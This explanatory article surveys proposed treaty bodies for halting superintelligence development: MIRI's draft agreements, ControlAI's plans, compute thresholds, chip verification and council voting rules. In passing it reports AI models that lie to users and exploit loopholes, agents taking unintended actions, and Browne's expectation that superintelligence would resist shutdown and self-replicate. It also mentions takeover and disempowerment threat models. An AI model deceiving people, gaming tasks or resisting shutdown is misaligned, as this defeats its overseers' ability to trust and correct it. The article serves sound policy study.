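# Treaty institutions proposed for a global halt to superintelligence

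## What a halt treaty must do and the treaty bodies used as models

A halt treaty would ban the development of artificial superintelligence worldwide until agreed conditions are met, while leaving other AI legal. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaigners have published several plans for one since 2024. The plans would generally set up new international bodies, with a council of states to make decisions, an agency to count AI chips and inspect data centres, scientific advisers, and a way to settle disputes. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. It contains a complete draft agreement (the "MIRI draft") under which the United States and China would lead a coalition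 of states.

### Superintelligence and the argument for a halt

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at human level in every cognitive domain. They want the halt to begin before AGI arrives, because AGI could take over AI research and reach ASI in months or a few years.

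In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts as superintelligent any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This threshold is much lower than MIRI's, and a literal reader could argue that the best commercial models already meet it. In Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence without reference to human intelligence. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

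Nobody can confirm that a system meets MIRI's or ControlAI's definition until it has been built. Both groups would therefore also regulate earlier steps that officials can check, such as chips, computation and certain lines of research. ControlAI calls these "precursors" and would make the automation of AI research a crime in its own right.

The argument for a halt starts from how developers make modern AI. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights, and no one can read a system's goals off those weights or set them by hand. Scher and colleagues point to models that lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks and give way to cleverly written prompts, despite their developers' best efforts. They infer that developers will probably be able to build a superintelligence before they learn how to align one (make it reliably pursue what people intend). A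 misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity, leaving no second attempt, but the argument does not depend on this being certain. Many experts, they note, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These odds are far higher than governments accept from nuclear power.

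On this view, a national ban would not be enough because rivals would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US-Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

Much of this is open to dispute. The survey figures are opinions about something without precedent. Some developers hope to hand alignment research to AI systems, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs may be unable to solve alignment or may be untrustworthy. They call the idea an irresponsible gamble, though they grant that it might work. They also concede that a halt has drawbacks: the loss of useful AI and of the American lead, secrets leaked through inspections, costs to industry and investors, and powers over chips and researchers that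 an authoritarian government could abuse.

The UK's AI minister told Parliament in September 2026 that AI agents had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators never intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported the incidents. These incidents are good evidence that control over present agents is weak. Whether they are also evidence of a risk of extinction depends on the rest of the argument.

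### What would stay legal, and why the plans count chips

Under the MIRI draft people could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building systems for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. The limits fall on new training. Their unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step; the total FLOP of a training run measures how much computation went into it. Scher and colleagues propose two compute thresholds:

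- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval and would train under monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, no one would need permission.

These limits are so low that nobody could lawfully repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. That training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use.

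The size of a run depends on four quantities:

training FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

An NVIDIA H100, the usual unit for comparing clusters of different chips, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second at its peak. Sixteen of them running at 40% of peak would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years. Sixteen H100-equivalents is the largest cluster the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities. An owner of that many chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do small experiments but could not reach the forbidden range in any useful time.

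Chips are convenient to control because they are specialized and expensive and very few firms can make them. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines TSMC needs to make them, and that the leading designs come overwhelmingly from NVIDIA. Frontier training takes thousands of these chips, in data centres that draw as much power as a small city. Outsiders can see these sites from orbit. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

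Better algorithms make AI more capable, as more chips do, so the MIRI draft would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. These methods give less conclusive evidence than counting the chips in a building.

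### The work this leaves for institutions

Someone has to run all this. The tasks, roughly in the order in which a new treaty would meet them, are to

- set the limits, meaning the compute thresholds, the largest unmonitored cluster and the list of restricted research;
- find and count chips, including those already sold, since a register of new production alone would miss enough old chips for a secret project;
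- inspect data centres to tell whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones, and look into suspicions about undeclared sites;
- judge which systems and training methods are safe enough to permit;
- change the rules as the technology moves;
- settle disputes, for instance over how much an inspector may see;
- respond to violations, with anything from diplomatic protest and sanctions to, in the MIRI draft, action to disrupt a superintelligence project;
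- decide when the halt ends.

The last task, deciding when to end the halt, is unusual in arms control. A halt on superintelligence is meant to end one day, unlike the ban on chemical weapons, which is permanent because nobody expects nerve gas to become safe. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might wait until the alignment field has a record of solving problems over many years, there is a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place, and a globally monitored project exists to continue development. They leave the details open. Some institution would have to declare that a scientific consensus exists, and its decision would affect enormous commercial and military interests.

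### The usual anatomy of a treaty organization

Most treaty organizations with inspectors have the same three parts. A conference of all the parties meets, usually once a year, to approve the budget, elect the governing council and set broad policy. The council, made up of a few dozen states, meets more often and makes the main decisions, including how to respond to a suspected breach. A secretariat, the permanent international staff under a director-general, collects declarations, sends out inspectors and writes reports. Four organizations are often cited as models for AI, but only two have all three parts functioning.

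| Organization | Meeting of all members | Smaller body | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | General Conference | Board of Governors, 35 states | Secretariat, Vienna |
| OPCW | Conference of the States Parties | Executive Council, 41 states | Technical Secretariat, The Hague |
| CTBTO Preparatory Commission | Plenary of the signatories | None yet; an Executive Council of 51 states once the treaty is in force | Provisional Technical Secretariat, Vienna |
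| Montreal Protocol | Meeting of the Parties | No single council; a committee of 14 runs the fund and a committee of 10 reviews compliance | Ozone Secretariat, Nairobi |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has about 180 member states. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Under these checks, called safeguards, states declare their nuclear material, and the agency uses measurements, seals, cameras and inspections to confirm that none is missing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material they hold for peaceful purposes. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes have no such obligation and choose to open only some civilian sites to inspection. An AI agency that followed this pattern would exempt the United States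 and China, the two countries it most needs to inspect.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and has 193 member states. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of members' declared stockpiles. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile, in 2023. Inspectors also visit commercial plants that make or use chemicals on the convention's lists. Of the four organizations, the OPCW has the most experience inspecting private industry.

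The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) was set up in 1996 to prepare for a treaty that is still not in force. About 187 states have signed the treaty, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The commission has nonetheless built a working network of about 300 stations that detect the vibrations and sounds of explosions underground, under water or in the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive traces. It cannot send inspectors until the treaty is in force.

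The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987 and in force since 1989, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations is a party. The protocol has no international inspectorate, and the parties report their own production, imports and exports. A fund helps developing countries pay for substitutes, and expert panels assess the science and the available technology. The parties have tightened the limits many times based on those assessments, which is the main reason the protocol interests people who want to regulate AI.

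### Where the nuclear and chemical comparisons hold

Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is based on how the two technologies are produced. A state that wants a bomb needs enrichment plants or reactors, which are large, costly and hard to hide. A developer that wants a frontier model needs a great many scarce chips in one of a limited number of places. In both cases, inspectors can measure an input instead of waiting for the finished product. The chemical weapons precedent also shows that inspectors can work inside a civilian industry without closing it down. In the House of Lords in January 2026, a speaker quoted by Westminster Brief cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of the world's countries have ratified, as an imperfect agreement that has still made the world safer.

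The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker on ownership. Governments own nuclear weapons, and they license and guard nuclear material closely. AI chips are commercial goods, mostly owned by technology companies that rent them to customers worldwide, and some are held by universities and small firms. The chemical industry is a closer match. In Sanders (2026), Senator Sanders urged Trump and Xi to ban superintelligence, using the arms deal that Reagan and Gorbachev reached in the 1980s as a model. That deal covered missiles already in the two governments' own arsenals, so they could count them without any company's consent.

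Dual use is also a harder problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it at an undeclared site is strong evidence of a violation. The same AI chips can run a customer-service model or train a forbidden one, so their presence alone doesn't show a violation. Inspectors must learn something about what the chips are computing, which is often what a company or an army most wants to keep secret.

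Compute thresholds also go out of date faster than nuclear ones. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might take, and physics keeps such figures fairly stable. But Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by about a factor of three a year. If a capability takes F₀ FLOP today, it takes F₀/3ᵗ after t years. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty is signed would take 10²² a little over four years later, and the unmonitored sixteen-chip cluster could do that much computation in 18 days. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

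A successful ban on research would slow this decline, so MIRI insists on one. If some research continued despite the ban, the threshold would become ineffective even if inspectors never found a violation. Miotti expects that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor at all, and treats this as a reason to act quickly.

A trained model also differs from fissile material because anyone who obtains the file can copy it. The MIRI draft mostly limits training, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the halt comes before anyone has trained a system that is catastrophically dangerous to run. After that, governments would also have to control the use of models, which is far more intrusive. That point may be near, at least in computer security. Miotti reports that in April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide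 release because it could carry out cyberattacks.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, points to a deeper difference in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. A nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, replicate itself or resist shutdown, but he expects a superintelligent system to do all three. Browne thinks this strengthens the case for a ban. It also means inspectors would have to meet a stricter standard. The nuclear order survived several states building bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including India and Pakistan, but if Browne is right, a halt treaty might not survive its first failure.

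*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that people who use decades-old organizations as models often underestimate how much global governance has changed since. States now tend to stretch existing rules or adapt existing bodies before they create new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. The IAEA's record shows that governments could build such an agency in 1957, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so now.

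### The politics in late 2026

Two national bills would commit their governments to seek an international ban, and neither is likely to pass. Sanders and Casar unveiled the US bill in September. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and allow prison terms of up to 20 years. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress, with President Trump resisting calls for more oversight. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the ControlAI bill the same month as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill and to use the UK's coming G20 presidency to pursue a treaty. The government replied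 that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), but it was open to narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate for 19 November at which Lake, a Welsh MP, would again press for British leadership through the G20. Support for a ban crosses party lines. Its backers, according to Miotti, include Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

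No government has announced negotiations on the text of a halt, even after several leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed that call but considered it too little for the urgency of the situation. The closest thing to such negotiations is a dialogue between the United States and China. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November about risks and benefits (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House added that the two leaders would say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), so "super intelligence" in a US-Chinese statement may mean AI of any kind. On 24 November, an opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed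 that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is far less than a halt. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

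## The bodies that the halt plans propose

No government is negotiating a halt, so researchers and campaigners have written all the designs for its institutions. They disagree most about how much a new international agency should do itself. In some plans, the agency's own staff would approve training runs and inspect data centres. In others, the United States and China would check each other while the agency kept the records. Still others would divide the work among national institutes.

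### A commission, a joint laboratory and a court

*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI published in 2024, has three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up regulators to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The regulators would license developers and could stop a training run, revoke a licence or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a secret project. Phase 2 is scientific work that might eventually make powerful AI controllable, such as learning to measure intelligence and to engineer systems that are safe by design.

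Phase 1 has three institutions. The International AI Safety Commission would oversee the treaty and its members' compliance. GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would be a joint laboratory to which members contribute money and researchers. An International AI Tribunal would rule on disputes. The separate tribunal is unusual. In both of MIRI's drafts, the council that oversees the inspectors also decides whether a state has broken the rules.

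A laboratory has both a scientific and a political purpose in a treaty that stops research. Someone must learn to control advanced AI before the halt can end, and states lose less by closing their own projects if they have a share in a common one. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested a stronger version, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Such a laboratory could end up building what the treaty forbids. A reader who commented on *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD raise money by selling stock and subscriptions, to make the plan more attractive to industry. But a laboratory with shareholders would be under pressure to release stronger models, and the commission would have to restrain its own sister organization.

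In the summary of *A Narrow Path*, the institutions' goal is an oversight system that does not collapse over time. The summary does not specify the commission's seats, a voting rule, a budget or how the tribunal's judges would be chosen. The order of the phases also creates a difficulty, because countries restrict their own developers in Phase 0, before the institutions that guard against defection are set up. Until then, a government that doubted its rivals could rely only on its own intelligence services.

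In the 2026 essay, Miotti called for a "trust but verify" regime in which each country prevents the development of superintelligence at home. Together, these countries would respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. The essay deals less with institutions than Miotti's earlier writing and mentions no commission, laboratory or tribunal.

### A council of two and a technical body

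The MIRI draft would create two bodies, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which serves as the secretariat. The council consists at first of the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites) and appoints the CTB's director-general. Both members must agree before the council acts, and either can veto a CTB decision. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with power or particular leverage over AI may join, but they leave this to negotiation. The council may also invite selected states to its sessions, where they can join the debate and see sensitive information but cannot vote.

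The director-general serves for four years, with one possible renewal, and the council can recall them. The CTB would start with seven divisions:

- Chip Tracking and Manufacturing Safeguards follows AI chips from the factory to the data centre.
- Chip Use Verification Safeguards checks what the chips in monitored data centres are doing.
- Research Controls, with representatives from every party, defines the restricted research and coordinates the checks on researchers.
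- Information Consolidation collects declarations, intelligence and whistleblowers' reports, and protects the people who supply them.
- Technical Reviews tests new models to find out whether the compute limits need to change.
- Administration and Finance, and Legal and Compliance, keep the organization running.

The CTB resembles the secretariat of the IAEA or the OPCW but would have much less independence. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer that wants to train a model above the Monitored Threshold reports the code, the data and the expected computation to the CTB. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then both approve the run. The CTB monitors the run and can pause it if the results are alarming.

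Under the draft, the two powers would also each run an independent verification effort built on their own intelligence services. The CTB must give both of them everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues say they centralized only the functions that have to be central, such as keeping and clarifying the limits. They considered giving the CTB an intelligence capability good enough to reassure governments by itself, but decided that this would be unprecedented. They also thought it unnecessary, because any state that understands the danger already has a strong reason to spy on possible violators.

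Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the comparison is weak because the Board has 35 members and the Council would start with two. Verification in the MIRI draft is closer to another precedent they cite, the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which the two sides inspected each other with no agency in between. Those treaties bound only the states that carried out the inspections, whereas the MIRI draft would extend a two-power arrangement to the whole world.

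Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is hard to fit into any of these designs because China would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues suggest nuclear safeguards as a model. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could open its chip factories to the CTB.

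Appendix C of the MIRI draft sets out six stages, and the treaty institutions appear only in Stage Four. In MIRI's plan, the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start to track chips at home and to develop verification methods. Next they open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. After that they negotiate limits and test inspection methods together, and only then conclude a treaty that other countries can join. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would be a small part of the second step.

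The gradual approach would let both governments try the CTB's methods on each other before it opened, but the delay would weaken a fixed compute limit. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the limit would be 27 times less strict after three years of preparation.

### What moved from the agency to the two powers

MIRI's researchers had earlier favoured a much stronger agency. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book online, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with the usual Conference of the Parties, Executive Council and secretariat. Every state would have one vote in the conference. The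 council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region.

ISIA's own staff would make most decisions. They would approve or refuse training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could order a run paused. They would authorize sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the staff certified their destruction. With a two-thirds vote of the council, the agency could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

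The November draft keeps many of these provisions, including the compute thresholds, the sixteen-chip limit, the seven divisions and the director-general's term. It mainly changes who controls the organization.

| Function | ISIA draft | MIRI draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of all parties | Annual, sets policy and adopts the budget | Review conference every three years |
| Governing council | 15 states | United States and China at first |
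| Approval of monitored training runs | ISIA | American and Chinese inspectors |
| Interviews with researchers, auditors inside risky organizations | ISIA | United States and China, coordinated by the CTB |
| Information about declared training runs | ISIA keeps it unless it finds a violation | The CTB passes everything to the United States and China |
| Amendments | All parties must accept | Executive Council decides |
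| Regular budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |

In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) still proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. Three months later, the proposed body's role was mostly to coordinate.

Scher and colleagues give three main reasons for the November arrangement. First, no agreement can work without the United States and China, so the decision-making should reflect their power. Second, neither will trust someone else's report on a question of survival, so each must be able to check the other to its own satisfaction. Third, a council of two can change the rules quickly because fewer governments have to agree. The third argument is the weakest, since two rivals who must both consent may well take longer than 15 states voting by majority, as US-Chinese trade negotiations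 suggest.

The other countries lose the most from the change. Under the ISIA draft, a French or Indian company that wanted to train a mid-sized model would open its code and data to agency staff bound to secrecy. Under the MIRI draft, the same material would be available to two foreign governments whose companies compete with its own. Countries outside the council pay nothing towards the regular budget, but they have no vote on policy, amendments or who runs the CTB. They also lose a check on the use of force. Both drafts allow attacks on a superintelligence project as a last resort and have the council review them afterwards, but only the ISIA draft has the council report its findings to a conference of all parties.

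Under the ISIA draft, a majority of the council could send inspectors into the United States or China against that country's will. This would help enforcement, but it gives both countries a strong reason not to sign. The commentary to the draft presents it as an illustration by people who are not experts in international law, and predicts that several treaties would cover its contents. It also advises against taking smaller steps first, arguing that waiting is unlikely to make the situation much clearer in time. MIRI's governance team later published a staged path as a concession to governments that disagree.

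### Plans that cap, slow or conditionally pause AI

Proposals to limit AI by treaty predate both drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other researchers have since looked for terms that governments might accept sooner, usually by letting development continue until it fails some test.

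*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and adds another, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Training would stay legal unless inspectors showed that a model was dangerous, whereas the MIRI draft bans large training runs without requiring such evidence. The conditional treaty would therefore burden industry much less, but it depends on tests that detect danger in time.

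Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. A framework convention states general aims, and its members add binding protocols later. The ozone regime developed in this way, with the Montreal Protocol following a convention signed in Vienna. One of CIGI's protocols could sort AI into four levels of risk:

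- Low-risk AI needs no international rules.
- Higher-risk AI needs a licence under common safety standards.
- Very high-risk AI may exist only in an international joint laboratory.
- AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity is forbidden until there are sufficient safety measures.

In the system that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, only the top level is a halt. For the whole system, they suggest a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a research laboratory and a mechanism for settling disputes. Their plan has the most complete set of bodies but is also the most tentative, since they write that the protocol "could" include these bodies and should build on existing ones where possible.

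Haydn Belfield, a British researcher, has proposed an International AI Agency that would monitor governments instead of companies. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the agency would certify that the regulation was good enough. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar uncertified states from importing advanced chips. This would reward compliance, because countries that want AI would have to accept the agency to get hardware. The import ban would have the least effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and on China, which makes some of its own.

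PauseAI, a campaign group, has focused on how to stop development rather than on an organization to decide when to stop. Its "Pause Button" is a set of controls on chips and their supply chain that governments would put in place in advance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a related idea in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Such a system would need less policing than an ordinary treaty, but the hardware does not yet exist at scale. Someone would also have to decide who may use the system and in what circumstances.

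A slowdown would need much the same verification as a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a July plan under which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Monitors would still have to count chips and watch training runs. They would also have to judge whether progress was too fast, which is harder to measure than whether a run has crossed a fixed limit.

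In all these plans, someone must eventually decide whether to relax the limits. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council would decide by default, because it controls the thresholds and the amendments. Finke proposes a separate organization, which the parties would found when the treaty begins. After a fixed period, it would set the conditions for safe development, and governments would then raise the compute limit in steps as developers met those conditions. A state could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

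Finke found no ready model for such a body in a survey of arms control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. None contained criteria for ending the treaty as a whole, and they deal mainly with withdrawal by a single state. An advantage of the proposal is that negotiators would not have to agree at the outset on what counts as safe, since experts disagree widely about it. It also postpones that argument to a date known in advance. Finke acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, developers who expect the limits to lapse can use the time to prepare for a rush, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure.

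### A central agency, a coordinator or a network

The plans fall roughly into three designs, which differ in who employs the inspectors and who receives their findings. In a central agency, international staff inspect and the agency draws the conclusions. ISIA is the clearest example, and the monitoring agency in CIGI's protocol and the commission in *A Narrow Path* also follow this design. In a thin coordinator, such as the CTB, states do most of the checking, while a small body sets common procedures and collects the results. In a network, such as the one in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, national institutes inspect the developers in their own countries and recognize one another's work, and any central body is minor. Belfield's agency combines the first and third designs, with a central body that inspects a network of national regulators.

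The best argument for a central agency is that most countries have no other way to check the United States and China. Brazil or Kenya cannot run an intelligence operation against a data centre in Inner Mongolia or Texas. If the halt is supposed to protect them too, they need inspectors who do not work for the US or Chinese government. An agency can also receive secrets that rivals would never show each other, and tell them only whether a violation has occurred.

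The IAEA's experience supports part of this argument. Scher and colleagues note that states gave the agency satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that intelligence from states also led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. The agency depended on national spying in both cases. But an accusation from an international inspectorate carries more weight with other countries than the same accusation from Washington, which is a good reason to have an inspectorate even if it discovers little by itself.

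An agency with so much authority could itself become dangerous, particularly if it controlled the hardware. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* goes furthest toward such control, proposing an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources that would gather most of the world's frontier computing capacity into a few secure facilities and coordinate safe development there. To prevent tyranny, states would keep the means to halt the organization, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. This limits the danger but brings back some of the mistrust that a central agency is supposed to reduce, because each state would have to worry about the others' power to intervene.

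A thin coordinator is the design that the two essential members, the United States and China, are most likely to accept, because each keeps its own inspectors and intelligence services and need not believe anyone else's report. If the coordinator is slow, incompetent or infiltrated, both countries still have their own evidence. By contrast, many IAEA members would have no evidence if the agency's inspectorate failed.

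The draft's council has two serious weaknesses. First, every joint decision depends on relations between the United States and China, which are worst when inspections matter most. If the council deadlocks over a suspected violation, the only remaining safeguard is unilateral action by a nuclear power. Second, other states have to trust the two governments not to make a private deal, such as one to raise their own limits, because the draft includes no body through which other states could stop it.

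The main argument for a network is that it could start soon. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries already have AI safety institutes with technical staff and access to frontier models, and governments linked some of them in an international network in 2024. The institutes would need new legal powers, but governments would not have to build an organization from scratch and would give up very little sovereignty.

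The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) makes a similar argument from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, states kept their own supervisors and financial rules but agreed that banks large enough to endanger the global system must meet shared standards, including extra capital. They coordinated through the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which bring national authorities together. Under this model, each country would set most of its own AI rules, and governments would agree on a narrow core of binding rules for the systems that threaten everyone.

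The comparison is useful for safety standards but much less so for a halt. Banking supervisors generally want the banks they oversee to be sound, whereas a government might want to hide its own AI project from the national institute that works for it. Even a sincere government can be undermined by its own officials. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent inspection teams from outside. A network of national institutes has no outside inspectors to send. China is also not a member of the existing network, so the most important mutual inspection, between the United States and China, would have to start from scratch here too.

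A network is therefore a reasonable way to run a conditional treaty among countries that trust one another, but it would enforce a ban between rivals poorly. For a halt, the choice is between the other two designs, and it depends on whether the greater danger is that the two powers refuse to join or that other countries refuse to be governed by them.

In the table below, a dash marks a function for which the plan's outline names no body.

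| Plan | Governing body | Monitoring body | Adjudicator | Research body | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path | International AI Safety Commission | The commission, with national regulators | International AI Tribunal | GUARD | Seats, votes and budget, none of which are in its summary |
| ISIA draft | Conference of the Parties and 15-state Executive Council | ISIA's Technical Secretariat | Executive Council | None; voluntary contributions for safety research | Technical annexes |
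| MIRI draft | Executive Council of the United States and China | The two powers and the CTB | Executive Council | None; the CTB develops verification methods | Which other states join the council |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | – | Network of AI safety institutes | – | – | What happens if a government shields its own developer |
| CIGI framework convention | Council | Agency for standards and monitoring | Adjudication mechanism | Joint laboratory and scientific commission | Which bodies would be new |
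| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | – | International AI Agency, checking national regulators | – | – | How to bind states that make their own chips |
| Pause Button | – | Controls on chips and their supply chain | – | – | Who decides to pause |

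## Who sits on the governing council and how it votes

The governing council of a treaty organization makes the decisions that its staff may not make alone. A state's influence on the council depends on whether it has a seat and how the council votes. The other members can outvote a state that has one vote in 35, unless the treaty requires that state's consent.

### Four voting rules

- Under a **simple majority**, a proposal passes with more than half of the votes. This rule protects the council's ability to act and gives minorities the least protection.
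- A **qualified majority** is a larger share, usually two-thirds. It protects large minorities but not single states.
- Under **consensus**, a proposal passes only if no member objects, so every member can protect its own interests.
- A **veto** is one member's right to stop a decision that would otherwise pass. It protects only the states that hold it.

Treaties also differ in whether they calculate the required majority from all members or only from those "present and voting". If all members count, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This difference can decide an outcome. In July 2009, the IAEA's Board of Governors chose Yukiya Amano as director-general by 23 votes to 11. He needed two-thirds of the votes cast, which would have been 24 if all 35 members had voted. One state abstained, so 23 was enough.

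Requiring consensus makes existing rules hard to change. In a halt treaty, the United States or China could block the other from loosening the limits on AI, but either could also block tightening them.

### Consensus and veto in the MIRI draft

Article III of the MIRI draft combines two of these rules. The Executive Council makes "proactive" decisions by consensus, while a decision by the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. The council may delegate specific powers to the CTB, and decisions under those powers then don't need the two governments' active approval. Scher and colleagues expect this to let the technical staff decide quickly.

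Delegation is also the draft's best protection against deadlock, but the council keeps some decisions for itself, such as the budget and the choice of director-general. Article III has no tie-breaker for these decisions and no rule for carrying over the previous year's budget. The United States and China could therefore paralyse the CTB without vetoing anything if they failed to agree on a director-general.

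The other parties, including any that the council invites to its debates, have no vote, even on changes to the treaty. According to MIRI's summary, amendments need only the council's consensus, so two governments could rewrite the obligations of all the others. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, often criticized as unequal, requires a majority of all parties to approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board. The amendment then binds only the states that ratify it.

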